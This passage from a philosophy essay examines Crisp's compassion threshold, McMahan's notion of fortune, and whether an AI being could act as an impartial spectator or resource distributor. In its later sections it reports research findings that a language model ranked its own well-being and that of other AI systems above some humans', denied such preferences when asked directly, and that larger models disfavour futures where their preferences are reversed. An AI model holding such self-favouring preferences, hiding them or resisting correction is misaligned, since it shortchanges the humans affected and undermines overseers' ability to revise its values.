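Crisp considers another explanation, McMahan's, as an alternative to his own. A dog with a low level of welfare may be flourishing, while a human at the same level would be very badly off. McMahan therefore distinguishes a being's welfare from its "fortune", which is how well its life is going relative to an appropriate standard. He thinks fortune is what matters for principles such as the priority view, or the principle that everybody is entitled to a decent minimum. If compassion follows fortune too, the flourishing dog has no special claim, because its life could hardly go better.

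The strongest evidence for this view is a case in which two beings have equal welfare but only one seems unfortunate. McMahan imagines that a stroke leaves the philosopher Bertrand Russell with the mind and welfare of a contented dog. Nearly everybody would call Russell terribly unfortunate, but nobody would say this of the dog. Crisp's spectator has trouble agreeing. If he compares their present welfare, they are at the same level. If he compares their whole lives, Russell's is far better, so the dog should get more compassion.

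Still, Russell's case doesn't quite show that fortune determines who has priority. Restoring his mind seems urgent, but it would also be an enormous benefit, and the size of the benefit might explain the urgency. If all we had to offer were a better biscuit, it would be much less clear that Russell should have it before the dog.

Anyone who uses fortune also has to say what standard it is measured against. McMahan rejects an obvious candidate, which is what is normal for the species. He imagines a chimpanzee genetically engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. It lives this way for some years, then suffers brain damage and spends the rest of its life contentedly among ordinary chimpanzees. By the standard of its species nothing is wrong with it, yet it has clearly suffered a misfortune. He then supposes that such enhanced chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones.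 This raises the norm for the species, so the ordinary chimpanzees now count as unfortunate even though nothing in their lives has changed, which McMahan finds absurd.

McMahan prefers to compare a being's welfare with the levels open to it given the highest capacities it has ever had, or had the inborn potential to develop. This accounts for the dog, the brain-damaged chimpanzee and Russell. He knows many readers will find one implication painful. Some people have had severe cognitive impairments since conception, and their capacities are no greater than those of some animals. By this standard they are not unfortunate as long as their lives go well for beings with their capacities. A compassion principle based on fortune would then give them no priority, although most people think their condition calls for compassion if anything does.

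Peter Vallentyne reached a similar position by thinking about equality. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you’re an egalitarian, how come you’re a speciesist?*, equality of welfare would require humans to transfer a great deal to animals, a result Vallentyne calls the "Problematic Conclusion". He proposes that we equalise fortune instead, meaning welfare relative to cognitive capacities. A human then needs much more welfare than a dog does to be equally fortunate.

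The Oxford Uehiro Centre post raises the objection about people with severe impairments and adds that capacities vary among everyone else. If two people are both at 50 and one is much cleverer, the cleverer one has the lower fortune and so the better claim to help. Vallentyne could say that differences in capacity stop counting above a certain level, such as the level needed for moral agency. But those capacities also come in degrees, and the post calls it doubtful that anyone can set the level without being arbitrary. Arneson makes the same complaint about setting a level at which a life is good "enough". The post favours accepting the Problematic Conclusion instead, partly on the grounds that most animals have terrible lives, and cites more than 60 billion land animals in the food industry alone.

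Those animals don't help decide between welfare and fortune, because a hen in a cramped cage is badly off even for a hen. The two views disagree only about animals like Crisp's dog, which has little welfare but nearly as much as it could have.

Crisp grants that it makes little sense to call a contented dog unfortunate. But he replies that the spectator might feel compassion for it because its capacities are so meagre, and that the idea that compassion follows welfare may be appealing enough that we don't need the notion of fortune. This is hard to reconcile with his next remark, that compassion is tied to a lack. The dog has no knowledge of astronomy, but it never could have had any. To count this as a lack, Crisp has to measure the dog against the lives of other beings, and he then needs some reason not to measure humans the same way.

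### Trillions of better-off beings

Crisp comes close to raising this difficulty himself. He wonders whether his verdict on the Beverly Hills case rests on too narrow a conception of welfare, and whether a spectator who knew of trillions of far better-off beings would raise the threshold. He finds this hard to answer, but on reflection his intuition is that eighty years of excellent human life would be enough for any being, and probably more than enough. He offers no argument for this, but there are several he could use.

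Crisp rejects equality and thinks comparative fairness has no value in itself, so he has good reason to deny that the threshold depends on how others are faring. The discovery of trillions of happy aliens changes nothing in any human life. If somebody in Beverly Hills had no claim to compassion yesterday, and her life is just as good today, it would be odd if she acquired a claim because astronomers had found the aliens. It would be odder still if she lost the claim again when a disaster struck them.

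The argument from comparative fairness works against the worry that better-off beings would *make* humans badly off. But Crisp's question about a narrow conception of welfare suggests a different worry, which the argument doesn't address, that knowing about such beings would show us that humans had been badly off all along. Someone who has only ever eaten turnips may think they are as good as food gets. Tasting something else doesn't make him worse fed, but he may then realise how poor his diet has been. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the trillions exist, because a fully informed spectator would know what lives like theirs would be like.

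McMahan's idea of fortune offers a second defence. McMahan observes that we don't consider ourselves unfortunate for not being gods, or animals unfortunate for being unable to live as well as we do. It isn't a misfortune to remain the kind of being one is, even though it would be good to become a higher kind. If that is right, somebody who has had eighty excellent years has had enough, however well beings elsewhere in the universe live.

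A defence based on fortune supports less than Crisp claimed, since he said that eighty years of excellent human life is enough for *any* being. Imagine a being that could live for thousands of years at a level no human can imagine, until an injury leaves it with only eighty years of excellent human life. By McMahan's standard it is unfortunate, like Russell after the stroke, and most people's reaction to Russell suggests that they would agree. The defence also implies that the contented dog has enough, which Crisp denied. It therefore keeps his verdict about humans but gives up his single standard and his verdict about the dog.

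A third argument comes from McMahan's later work on enhancement. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) argues that a being's interest in its own future good is weaker when it has less psychological continuity with its future self. A fetus has little mental connection with the adult it will become, so McMahan thinks its present interest in that adult's life is weak. The same applies to any being with very limited capacities that could acquire much greater ones. He concludes that there is no significant reason to enhance an animal's mind for the animal's own sake, because the enhanced animal would have so little in common with the original.

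We can extend this to humans. If a life at 10,000 requires a mind so different from ours that hardly any of our memories, plans or attachments would matter to it, then a human has only a weak interest in being transformed into something that could live such a life. The spectator would have no strong reason to regret, for her sake, that she never will. This gives us a reason, beyond the intuition about eighty years, to think that humans' lack of welfare far beyond the human range doesn't call for compassion.

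However, this argument concerns only transformations, so it doesn't affect a person at 80 who could reach 90 as the same sort of person, or somebody who could have another forty healthy years. It may not rule out gradual enhancement either, since somebody who changed a little each year might remain closely connected to herself at every step. Nor does it count against the biscuits, which the dog can enjoy as a dog. The argument also implies that there is only a weak reason, for the individual's own sake, to give normal capacities to a fetus or an adult with radical cognitive limitations, which McMahan acknowledges is highly counterintuitive. He thinks there is a strong but impersonal reason to do this for a fetus, which is that a better life will be lived instead of a worse one. That reason could apply to enhancing humans too, but it isn't compassion, which Crisp describes as a concern for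 particular individuals.

We also have some reason to distrust the figure of eighty, since it is roughly how long people in rich countries now live. McMahan points out that our sense of who is unfortunate shifts with the group we have in mind. Nobody pities him for being unable to walk on walls, but he thinks he might feel unfortunate if enough other people learned to do it. If most people lived to 300, a death at eighty would probably strike us as a death at twenty-five does now. And if dogs could reason about the question, some might conclude that a dozen years of good food and company was enough for any being. An intuition that so closely matches the best lives we are used to is weak evidence about what is enough for beings in general, though this doesn't prove Crisp wrong.

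### Three thresholds

The following example is invented, because neither Crisp nor McMahan compares the possible standards on a single case. A contented dog has a welfare level of 3, humans are at 60, and AI beings, assumed to have welfare, are at 10,000. The dog could reach at most 5, and a human at most 100. The highest level the AI beings could reach is hard to guess, so the table gives two possibilities.

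| Standard for having enough | Threshold | Who has absolute priority |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed level | 50 for everybody | The dog, over humans and AI beings |
| Half the highest level anybody has reached | 5,000 for everybody | The dog and the humans, over AI beings |
| Half the best level open to each being, if AI beings could reach 12,000 | Dog 2.5, humans 50, AI beings 6,000 | Nobody |
| Half the best level open to each being, if AI beings could reach 30,000 | Dog 2.5, humans 50, AI beings 15,000 | The AI beings, over humans and the dog |

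With the threshold fixed at 50, humans have no special claim against the AI beings, although they have less than a hundredth of the AI beings' welfare. The Beverly Hills case has the same result, but the gap there is much smaller. The dog has absolute priority over everybody else. A fixed threshold of 50 therefore gives the wrong answer about both the humans and the dog for anyone who hoped that compassion would protect humans from being neglected in favour of AI beings, and who thought the biscuits absurd.

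Setting the threshold at half the highest level puts humans far below it. A human who could go from 60 to 62 then has priority over any number of AI beings who could each gain thousands of units. But the threshold depends on how the best-off beings are doing. If the AI beings rise to 20,000, the threshold rises to 10,000. If they all disappear and the best-off being left is a human at 60, the threshold falls to 30 and every human loses her priority, although her own life hasn't changed. Crisp can't accept such a threshold without bringing back the comparisons he rejected along with equality.

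McMahan's examples suggest that comparisons like this depend on which group people belong to. In the first, a person wakes up to find that everybody else's mental capacities have greatly increased overnight. She would be unfortunate, partly because she would be lonely and unable to compete, and partly because she had always measured herself against those people. In the second, she lives in a small colony on a distant planet and hears that everybody on Earth has improved in this way. She probably wouldn't feel unfortunate. Crisp's trillions are like the people on Earth in the second example, but AI beings who lived and worked among humans might be more like the people around her in the first.

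Loneliness and failure in competition would lower human welfare directly, so any standard could take account of them. If living beside AI beings brought humans from 60 down to 45, they would be below even the fixed threshold of 50. That leaves only the fact that humans are worse off than the AI beings. McMahan thinks such comparisons have no place in noncomparative principles, under which a being must be badly off by some absolute measure. His later account of fortune is partly comparative, and Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that it leaves more room for considering a being's species than McMahan recognises. But if species sets the comparison, humans are compared with other humans, and the AI beings' good fortune gives humans no claim.

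The third standard measures how close each being comes to the best life open to it. The dog and the humans are both at 60 per cent of their best level, so neither has priority. If the AI beings could reach at most 12,000, nobody has priority. If they could reach at most 30,000, they alone fall below half of their best level, and their high potential gives them absolute priority over humans. Vallentyne's proposal has a similar implication. It protects humans from having to give up a great deal for animals with lesser capacities, but the same reasoning would require humans to give way to beings with greater capacities.

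This standard also depends on what technology is available. McMahan admits that he can't say where inborn potential ends and external improvement begins. If eye transplants are routine, we say that a person born with defective eyes has the potential for sight. Suppose AI beings could augment human brains so that humans could live at a level of 10,000, and this counted as potential. Humans at 60 would then be at less than one per cent of their best level and would have an overwhelming claim. The same technology might also work on dogs, which could then have a similar claim.

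### Keeping the human and dropping the dog

Many people would like a rule that gives a contented human some priority over vastly better-off AI beings, but gives a contented dog none over humans in pain. Such a rule is hard to find. A capacity-based standard removes the dog's priority because the dog is doing well for its kind, but it removes the human's priority for the same reason. A fixed threshold high enough to give the human priority also gives it to the dog.

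Combining the two standards doesn't help. Requiring a being to be both below a high fixed line and badly off by its own standards excludes the dog and the human, while requiring only one of these includes them both. No rule can give the human priority but not the dog if it depends only on a being's welfare and the share of its best possible welfare it has, and never gives a being less priority for having less welfare. The dog has the same share as the human and less welfare, so it must get at least as much priority.

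Anyone who wants to separate them needs to appeal to some other difference, such as membership in the human species. McMahan considers whether this membership could be a special relation, like kinship, that permits people to favour their own. He is sceptical, because sharing a species involves no personal ties or shared values, and looks uncomfortably like sharing a race. He also notes that a Martian would have no such reason to favour humans. Crisp's spectator, who has no favourites, would not have one either.

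A more promising difference is that humans are persons. McMahan observes that, on many theories, only beings with certain psychological capacities, such as rationality and autonomy, have claims of justice. Crisp could accept such a restriction, set a high threshold and apply it only to persons. The human at 60 would then have priority over the AI beings, and the dog would have priority over no one.

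He would have to give up the words "any being", though. A dog in agony would have a claim only on the spectator's benevolence, not on his compassion, and a spectator who responded that way would seem to have the vice that compassion was supposed to remedy. The rule would also exclude people with the most severe cognitive impairments. The restriction might put other humans at risk too. McMahan thinks that beings above a certain threshold of capacity have an inherent worth that lower beings lack. If there can be one such threshold, there could be another above the human range, and AI beings who had crossed it could exclude humans from their principles of justice on the same grounds that humans now exclude dogs.

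Giving up absolute priority does more to reduce the problem. Suppose the line is fixed at 5,000 and priority below it is only a matter of weight. A unit of welfare counts eleven times as much for the dog as for an AI being, and ten times as much for a human. If we replace the humans at 60 with Crisp's humans at 6, and keep their weight at ten for simplicity, relieving one person's pain has a value of 140, compared with 11 for the biscuits. The dog's welfare still has more weight per unit, but the absurd result no longer follows.

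Humans are less secure against the AI beings on this view. Fourteen units for a human still have a value of 140, but an AI being that could get 141 units from the same resources would come first. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, who turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can, might easily get that much. Benbaji's observation about the size of benefits explains why humans should usually come before dogs, but by the same reasoning, AI beings who had much more to gain than humans would usually come before humans.

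## Could an AI being be the impartial spectator?

If AI beings lived far better than humans, humans would have reason to want a high compassion threshold and AI beings a low one. Neither group could comfortably let the other decide where an impartial spectator's compassion ends. But an AI being might know far more than any human about everyone's situation, which is a reason to ask one. Whether it could be the spectator depends on which of three jobs we want the spectator to do.

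Crisp uses the spectator as a device for thinking, so neither an AI being nor a human can fill the role. He asks what somebody with certain traits would feel, and the question makes sense even if nobody has those traits. Courts do something similar when they ask what a reasonable person would have done to avoid an accident, without having an actual person in mind.

An adviser estimates what the spectator would feel. A human or a machine can do this well or badly, and may not need all the spectator's traits to do it. A doctor, for example, can tell that a patient is in agony without being in agony herself.

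A distributor controls resources and decides who gets them. It may rely on an adviser's estimates, but it also has to act on them, and the people affected can ask who gave it the right to decide.

| Objection to an AI being | Spectator as a device | Adviser | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't understand human lives | Doesn't apply, because we stipulate that the spectator does | Applies | Applies |
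| It has a stake in the outcome | Doesn't apply, because we stipulate that the spectator has none | Applies if the advice affects AI beings | Applies if AI beings could gain or lose |
| It feels nothing | Applies if the spectator's reaction has to be a feeling | Applies only if accurate estimates require feeling | Applies only if acting on the estimates requires feeling |
| Nobody gave it authority | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply while people can ignore the advice | Applies |

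### Knowledge and consistency

Crisp's spectator enters into the situation of everyone affected, which no human can do for the 15,010 people in his case of pain relief and chocolates. Adrian Piper (1991), in *Impartiality, Compassion, and Modal Imagination*, argues that compassion requires keeping another person's experience as vividly in mind as one's own, and she concedes in a footnote that this becomes less realistic as the number of people grows. She suggests that comparing people two at a time might help. For 15,010 people, this would take more than 112 million comparisons, which a fast enough AI being might get through.

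Better information would often change a verdict without changing anybody's moral views. An adviser has to know how badly off people are and how much they would gain. People may expect a treatment to raise a patient from 22 to 24, for example, when it would really raise her to 60. An AI being could be a great help in finding this out.

An AI spectator might also be more consistent than a human. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked each model to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer. Then they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. An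 adviser this consistent could help expose circular priorities, such as those that Timmer's two thresholds seem to produce.

But an AI being could know every fact about the 15,010 people and still not know whether compassion ends at 30 or at 60. It could apply either threshold consistently.

### Entering into a human life

Piper's account starts from what she calls modal imagination, the ability to picture what is possible as well as what one has experienced. A man without it whose toe had been crushed by a falling piano could still remember the pain. But if he then saw a piano land on somebody else's toe and watched her hop about, he couldn't imagine her pain, because he has only ever felt his own.

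This imagining can be shallow or deep. Somebody who skims a charity's letter about a famine and throws it away may have understood every word, but the suffering remains what Piper calls a surface object of imagination. Another reader might be too overwhelmed by the same letter to write a cheque. Piper calls the first failing self-absorption and the second vicarious possession. A compassionate person avoids both. She understands the sufferer's state from the inside, feels sympathy and is disposed to help, and she never confuses the sufferer's experience with her own reaction. The two must be equally vivid to her but needn't be equally intense, so she doesn't have to hurt as much as he does.

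Piper thinks people can imagine experiences they haven't had. Music, fiction and first-person accounts can extend what they can feel, and she suspects that those who say a man can't understand what rape is like for a woman are often just not interested in finding out. An AI being could have read far more such accounts than any human. It could also check its understanding in the way Piper recommends, by describing a person's state to that person, asking whether the description is right and correcting it if it isn't.

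But reading may not be enough. Piper says that for a self-absorbed person, terms such as "grief" and "starvation" are empty words, because they produce no corresponding response. A human who reads about a famine has at least been hungry. An AI being that has never had a body might have nothing comparable to build on. Saying the right things wouldn't show that the words meant anything to it, since, as Piper points out, a clever dissembler could say them too.

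A being with much richer experiences than ours might make a different mistake. Piper describes people who think they are so much more sensitive than a sufferer that they suffer more on his behalf than they imagine he could himself. She calls this bias surrogate martyrdom. An AI being whose own life is at 10,000 might be horrified to imagine itself reduced to a human life at 60, even if the human was having a good day. Piper would say the AI had failed to imagine the human's experience. Smith might be more sympathetic to the AI's reaction, since his onlookers feel much the same pity for a man who has lost his reason and is laughing.

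Piper also doubts that anybody can compare different people's welfare objectively. Suppose everyone had a mole on the forehead that turned from pink to blue as they became more satisfied. Piper's turns bright blue when she receives $500, and yours turns the same blue only when you receive $500,000. We couldn't conclude that you were equally satisfied, because the same shade might go with different amounts of satisfaction in different people. She thinks the obstacle is that there are two subjects, not that their minds are hidden, so knowing more about brains or computers wouldn't remove it. There may still be a fact about who is better off, and somebody who imagines both lives vividly can compare how each affects her. But a human and an AI being are very different selves, so the same two lives might affect them differently, and they might disagree about how far apart the lives are in welfare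 before they discussed thresholds.

### Both sides have a stake

A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before her should step aside. An AI being that had to divide resources between humans and AI beings would have the same conflict of interest, and so would a human. If humans and AI beings are the only candidates, there is nobody to replace them. An AI being might be better placed to judge a dispute among humans, if it had no ties to any of them.

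Impartiality also doesn't determine which principle to apply, because Piper treats it as a requirement on how somebody applies a principle. A housing agency that is supposed to distribute money according to need would be biased if it gave equal weight to the interests of homeless people and billionaire property developers. Under another principle, equal weight might be correct. An AI being could scrupulously apply the rule "give resources to whoever will get the most welfare from them", and humans could just as scrupulously apply the rule "help whoever has least". The first rule names no group, but if Shulman and Bostrom are right about super-beneficiaries, following it could send nearly everything to AI beings.

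Piper's strict impartiality rules out bias against oneself as well. She criticises the usual advice, to put yourself in the other person's place or to discount your own interests, because it corrects only for selfishness. By this standard, an AI being that always put humans first would be as biased as one that always put AI beings first. Humans might prefer a distributor that put them first, but they couldn't cite its concern for them as evidence of what an impartial spectator would feel.

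Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence about how language models weigh one group against another. They asked models to choose between different quantities of different goods, such as lives in various countries. For each good *X*, they turned the choices into a curve giving the utility of *N* units:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The numbers *a* and *b* vary from good to good. Two quantities are equivalent when their curves reach the same height. If lives in two countries have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth *e* raised to the power (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a* lives in the second. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten lives in the United States were equivalent to one in Japan. In another test, which measured well-being in health-adjusted years of life, GPT-4o's choices put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above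 that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may answer that it has no such preferences when asked directly.

A spectator with no favourites would not choose like this. But GPT-4o had to answer "A" or "B" without giving reasons, and nobody received anything as a result, so the choices may not predict how it would distribute real resources. The researchers also inferred utility from how reliably a model picks one option over another, so a logarithmic curve doesn't necessarily mean indifference to large numbers. On such a curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A model might therefore pick 2,000 over 1,000 about as reliably as two over one, but this wouldn't tell us how much it would sacrifice for the extra thousand.

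The experiment is even less informative about Crisp's threshold. To find where special concern ends, researchers would have to vary how well off the beneficiaries already were, but these exchange rates depend only on who benefits and by how much. A model's preference for "its own well-being" also doesn't show that it has well-being.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they modelled on United States census data. The model's political biases shrank, even in new scenarios. Similar training might remove a bias toward one country, but a developer could presumably also use it to instil a preference for a threshold of 30 or of 60, and the model's later verdicts would then reflect the developer's choice.

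### Pity and the fear of suffering

An old tradition gives a further reason to doubt that very fortunate beings would feel compassion for humans. In the *Rhetoric* (book II, chapter 8), Aristotle defines pity as pain at a destructive or painful evil that befalls somebody who doesn't deserve it, and that we might expect to befall ourselves or someone close to us. He concludes that people who think themselves supremely fortunate don't feel pity, because they suppose that nothing bad can happen to them. (People who have already lost everything don't feel it either, since they have nothing left to fear.)

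Jean-Jacques Rousseau makes a similar claim in book IV of *Emile*, his 1762 treatise on education. He says we pity others only for ills we believe we could suffer too. Kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men, and the rich are hard on the poor because they don't fear becoming poor. He adds that the rich console themselves for the harm they do by supposing the poor too stupid to feel it.

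AI beings might be exempt from many human ills. One that kept copies of itself and needed no food would have no reason to fear old age or hunger. If Aristotle and Rousseau are right, the safer AI beings became, the less they might feel for humans, even though humans would then be worse off by comparison.

Compassion does not seem to require this kind of fear. People can pity those whose position they will never be in, as adults pity a baby with colic and McTaggart pitied his cat. Many religious people believe in a compassionate God whom nothing can harm. Fear may make people notice suffering without being part of compassion itself. Even Aristotle's definition includes harm to those close to us, so it allows a being that is itself safe to feel compassion if its friends are vulnerable. An AI being attached to particular humans would have something to fear on their behalf.

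In any case, Crisp has to reject the requirement that one be at risk to feel compassion, because his spectator has no personal stake in the outcome and so could never meet it, whether human or not. He doesn't tie his model to a particular conception of compassion, so he can stipulate a spectator who is safe but not callous.

But nobody can stipulate what an actual adviser or distributor is like. If safety tends to make beings callous, an AI being might be callous however well informed it was. There is some reason to worry about this, since humans are in no danger of becoming battery hens and mostly show them very little compassion. Another of Rousseau's maxims raises a doubt about human advisers too. He thinks people can put themselves in the place of those more pitiable than themselves, but not of those who are happier. If so, humans might be bad at putting themselves in the place of AI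 beings and might underestimate what those beings stand to lose.

### Does the spectator have to feel anything?

Theorized compassion means giving special weight to the interests of the badly off, which a machine could do without feeling anything. Given the welfare levels and Crisp's schedule of weights, a spreadsheet could calculate which outcome to prefer. If an impartial spectator needs nothing more, an unfeeling AI could imitate one perfectly, but somebody would first have to supply the weights and the threshold.

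Crisp hoped to find the threshold by asking where compassion stops. An adviser that feels no compassion can't find that point by examining its own reactions, so it has to estimate it from the reactions of beings who do feel compassion, such as humans. That may be good enough for advice. A colour-blind chemist can use an instrument to tell which paints other people will see as red, but she needs their reports to calibrate it. The adviser would likewise need human reports about compassion, and these disagree at exactly the levels in dispute. On Piper's account, an unfeeling adviser would not be compassionate, because compassion includes fellow feeling as well as understanding and a disposition to help.

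Current AI systems can produce words that people find compassionate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a human and one by the language model GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was and chose the better one. In two experiments, the human replies came from the five best of ten people recruited online, and in the other two they came from trained volunteers at crisis helplines in Toronto. In all four, participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate on average, even when labels told them which reply came from AI.

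*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them AI replies were rated at least as empathetic as physicians'. In one, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), clinicians compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, but only 4.6% of the physicians'. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that ChatGPT's answers were also significantly longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

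People may still prefer to hear from a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine, for example, arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died in his sleep, and then to pick a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". Three experiments of this kind had 543 participants, and a fourth used people's own experiences. Participants chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher when they chose them. Wenger and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human.

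These ratings measure how people respond to a text, and no rating can establish that its author feels anything. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend solely on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy keeps its value even if the child doubts it is genuine. By the same reasoning, a reader's gratitude doesn't make the author compassionate.

The studies also use "compassion" more broadly than Crisp does. Half of the experiences Ovsyannikova and colleagues wrote up were happy, and a warm reply to those expresses what Crisp would call benevolence. Nobody had to give anything up for the replies, either. An AI system can write kindly to both the person at 22 and the people at 26, but the spectator has to decide who gets the resources.

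### An adviser with its user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would give moral advice without having emotions. A user tells it what she values, or it works out her moral rules from her answers to questions. It then gathers the relevant facts and reports which option fits her values best. If she cares about animals, for instance, it might recommend a restaurant that buys no meat from intensive farms.

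Giubilini and Savulescu present their AI adviser as a version of Firth's ideal observer. It is consistent and dispassionate, and it favours no one unless the user tells it to. The main difference is that Firth's observer knows all the nonethical facts, but a working program has to be selective, so they let the user's values determine which facts it considers. Its advice about what the user ought to do therefore depends on the user's own principles, whereas Firth's observer would react in the same way whoever was asking.

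This difference is crucial for the compassion threshold. The adviser will tell a user who thinks compassion ends at 50 that humans at 60 have no priority over AI beings at 10,000, and it will tell a user who thinks compassion ends at 5,000 that they do. It has served both users correctly, but it has no view about which is right.

Giubilini and Savulescu think surprising advice could lead users to revise their principles. A utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving half her income to charity might decide to give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Someone who combines absolute priority with a threshold of 5,000 might be surprised at how much AI beings would have to forgo for one human, and then lower the threshold or give up absolute priority. This is a benefit, and it resembles how Crisp tests principles against cases. But the user still decides what to revise, so any partiality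 toward humans she started with may survive.

An adviser that takes its values from the user would serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a group of moral experts could build in basic limits, such as never recommending killing or theft. Most people could agree on those limits, but they would not agree on one that fixed the compassion threshold. Whoever chose the experts would have a large influence on where the threshold was set.

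Critics of Firth's theory complain that it neglects emotions, and the same complaint applies to the adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions mostly serve as shortcuts for calculation and as alarms that draw attention to what matters, and that software could eventually do both jobs better. They admit that humans need emotions to act on their moral judgements and that, if approval is an emotion, software couldn't supply the approval with which people accept those judgements. The adviser might tell its user that compassion is appropriate and encourage her to feel it, but only she would feel it. This seems fine for an adviser. An AI distributor would have to act by itself, but it may not need emotions to do so, since ordinary software already carries out instructions without any.

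*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) aims at something closer to an impartial spectator, an AI that helps correct human moral judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias. Its test case is the allocation of kidneys for transplant. The method combines building moral principles into the system with having it learn from human judgements. This looks promising when the competing patients are all human. In a conflict between humans and AI beings, however, the system would be learning from one of the parties, and somebody would have to decide whether humans' concern for their own kind was a bias to correct or a value to keep.

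### When human and AI spectators disagree

Suppose a human adviser and an AI adviser each estimate where the impartial spectator's compassion ends. The human says 5,000 and the AI says 50, so they disagree about whether humans at 60 have priority over AI beings at 10,000.

The advisers might disagree because one of them misunderstands the lives they are comparing. John Stuart Mill thought that those who know two kinds of life should judge between them, and that a pig who disagrees with a human knows only its own side. An AI being that had somehow experienced human life as well as its own would be better able to judge how good each is. It might discover that humans are at 40, and the two advisers would then agree that humans have priority. But if it confirmed that humans are at 60, its wider experience wouldn't establish whether 60 is enough.

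Partiality is another possible cause, and we can test for it by asking each adviser about a reversed case, in which humans are at 10,000 and AI beings at 60. If the AI being now puts the threshold at 5,000, it was favouring its own kind, and a human who switched to 50 would be doing the same. Passing the test is weaker evidence of impartiality than failing it is of bias, because an AI being that knows the reversed case will never arise loses nothing by saying 50 both times.

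Settling the matter by counting advisers would also be a mistake. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. A thousand AI advisers trained on the same texts might therefore provide little more evidence than one. Humans are not fully independent either, since they share an interest in a high threshold.

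If both advisers understand the lives and have no bias, they may have different kinds of compassion. If ideal observers disagreed in the same way, putting humans at 60 first would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's analysis, which requires all ideal observers to react alike. Crisp couldn't choose between the advisers without the independent account of justice that Benbaji asks him for.

The advisers would still agree about many cases. A human at 20 is below both thresholds, so both advisers would put her before any AI being at 10,000. At 60, the distributor would have to decide on other grounds, such as earlier promises or who owns the resources, so much would depend on who the distributor was. An AI distributor might also be hard to correct. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more strongly larger models held a preference, the lower they tended to rank futures in which it had been reversed.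 They stress that this doesn't show that present models resist having their values changed. But humans who expected to disagree with an AI distributor about the threshold would be wise to settle how to revise the threshold before handing over the resources.

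## Would compassion for humans stop at bare comfort?

Imagine that AI beings run the world and look after its humans. Every human has enough to eat, a safe and warm place to live and a good doctor, but little beyond that. If the impartial spectator's compassion ends at bare comfort, these humans have no special claim to anything more, however well the AI beings live. Crisp never commits to a number for the compassion threshold, but he thinks compassion continues past this point. His remark that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for any being suggests as much, since few people would call bare comfort a high-quality life. He also argues for this view, starting from the difference between compassion and need.

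### When needs run out

Crisp rejects the view that compassion ends once people have what they need. That view may seem plausible because we tend to think somebody in need should come before people who aren't. He imagines a society with a large number of very wealthy, flourishing people and one group that is very poor but has everything it needs. The group's nonbasic needs are met as well as its basic ones, and Crisp leaves readers to decide which needs are basic. He thinks compassion still favours moving at least some resources from the wealthy to the poor, even if the poor would spend them on things they couldn't be said to need.

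We could keep the link between compassion and need by broadening the word "need" to cover everything that compassion covers. Crisp points out that this wouldn't help us find the threshold, because we would still have to work out where compassion ends.

The example, like Beverly Hills, has the weakness of describing people by their money. If the poor group live contentedly at a welfare level of 85, they are better off than the Rich in Beverly Hills, and Crisp would give them no priority. The argument works only if their welfare is fairly low, say 40, even though they need nothing. That seems possible, since a person could have all she needs and still have dull work, few pleasures and little to look forward to.

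Benevolence might also explain our reaction. Extra money usually does more good for a poor person than for a wealthy one, so a spectator with no special concern for the badly off would also transfer some from the wealthy to the poor. Freiman (2012), in *Why Poverty Matters Most*, makes a similar point about the judgement that the super-rich should do more for the worse off than the rich should. He thinks the best explanation is that wealth is worth less to people the more of it they have. To isolate compassion, we have to suppose that a transfer takes exactly as much welfare from the wealthy as it gives the poor. A benevolent spectator is then indifferent, so anybody who still favours the transfer has some special concern for the poor.

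Even then, we may be comparing the poor with the people around them, which an absolute threshold rules out. The example can include the wealthy as people who have something to give, but their good fortune isn't supposed to make the poor more pitiable.

We can check by keeping the choice the same and changing the bystanders. Some villagers are at 40 and have everything they need, while their neighbours are at 55. A gift could raise either one villager or one neighbour by two units. In one version, a billion people whom the choice doesn't affect live nearby at 95, and in the other, nobody else exists. If the threshold is 50, the villager comes first in both versions because only the villager is below it.

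Many readers will probably feel less concern for the villagers in the second version, where they seem to have modest lives and slightly more comfortable neighbours. These readers were comparing the villagers with the wealthy, and Crisp can't count that part of their reaction as evidence for an absolute line. Readers whose concern stays the same give Crisp better evidence that compassion continues after needs are met, though a prioritarian would share their reaction and deny that compassion stops anywhere.

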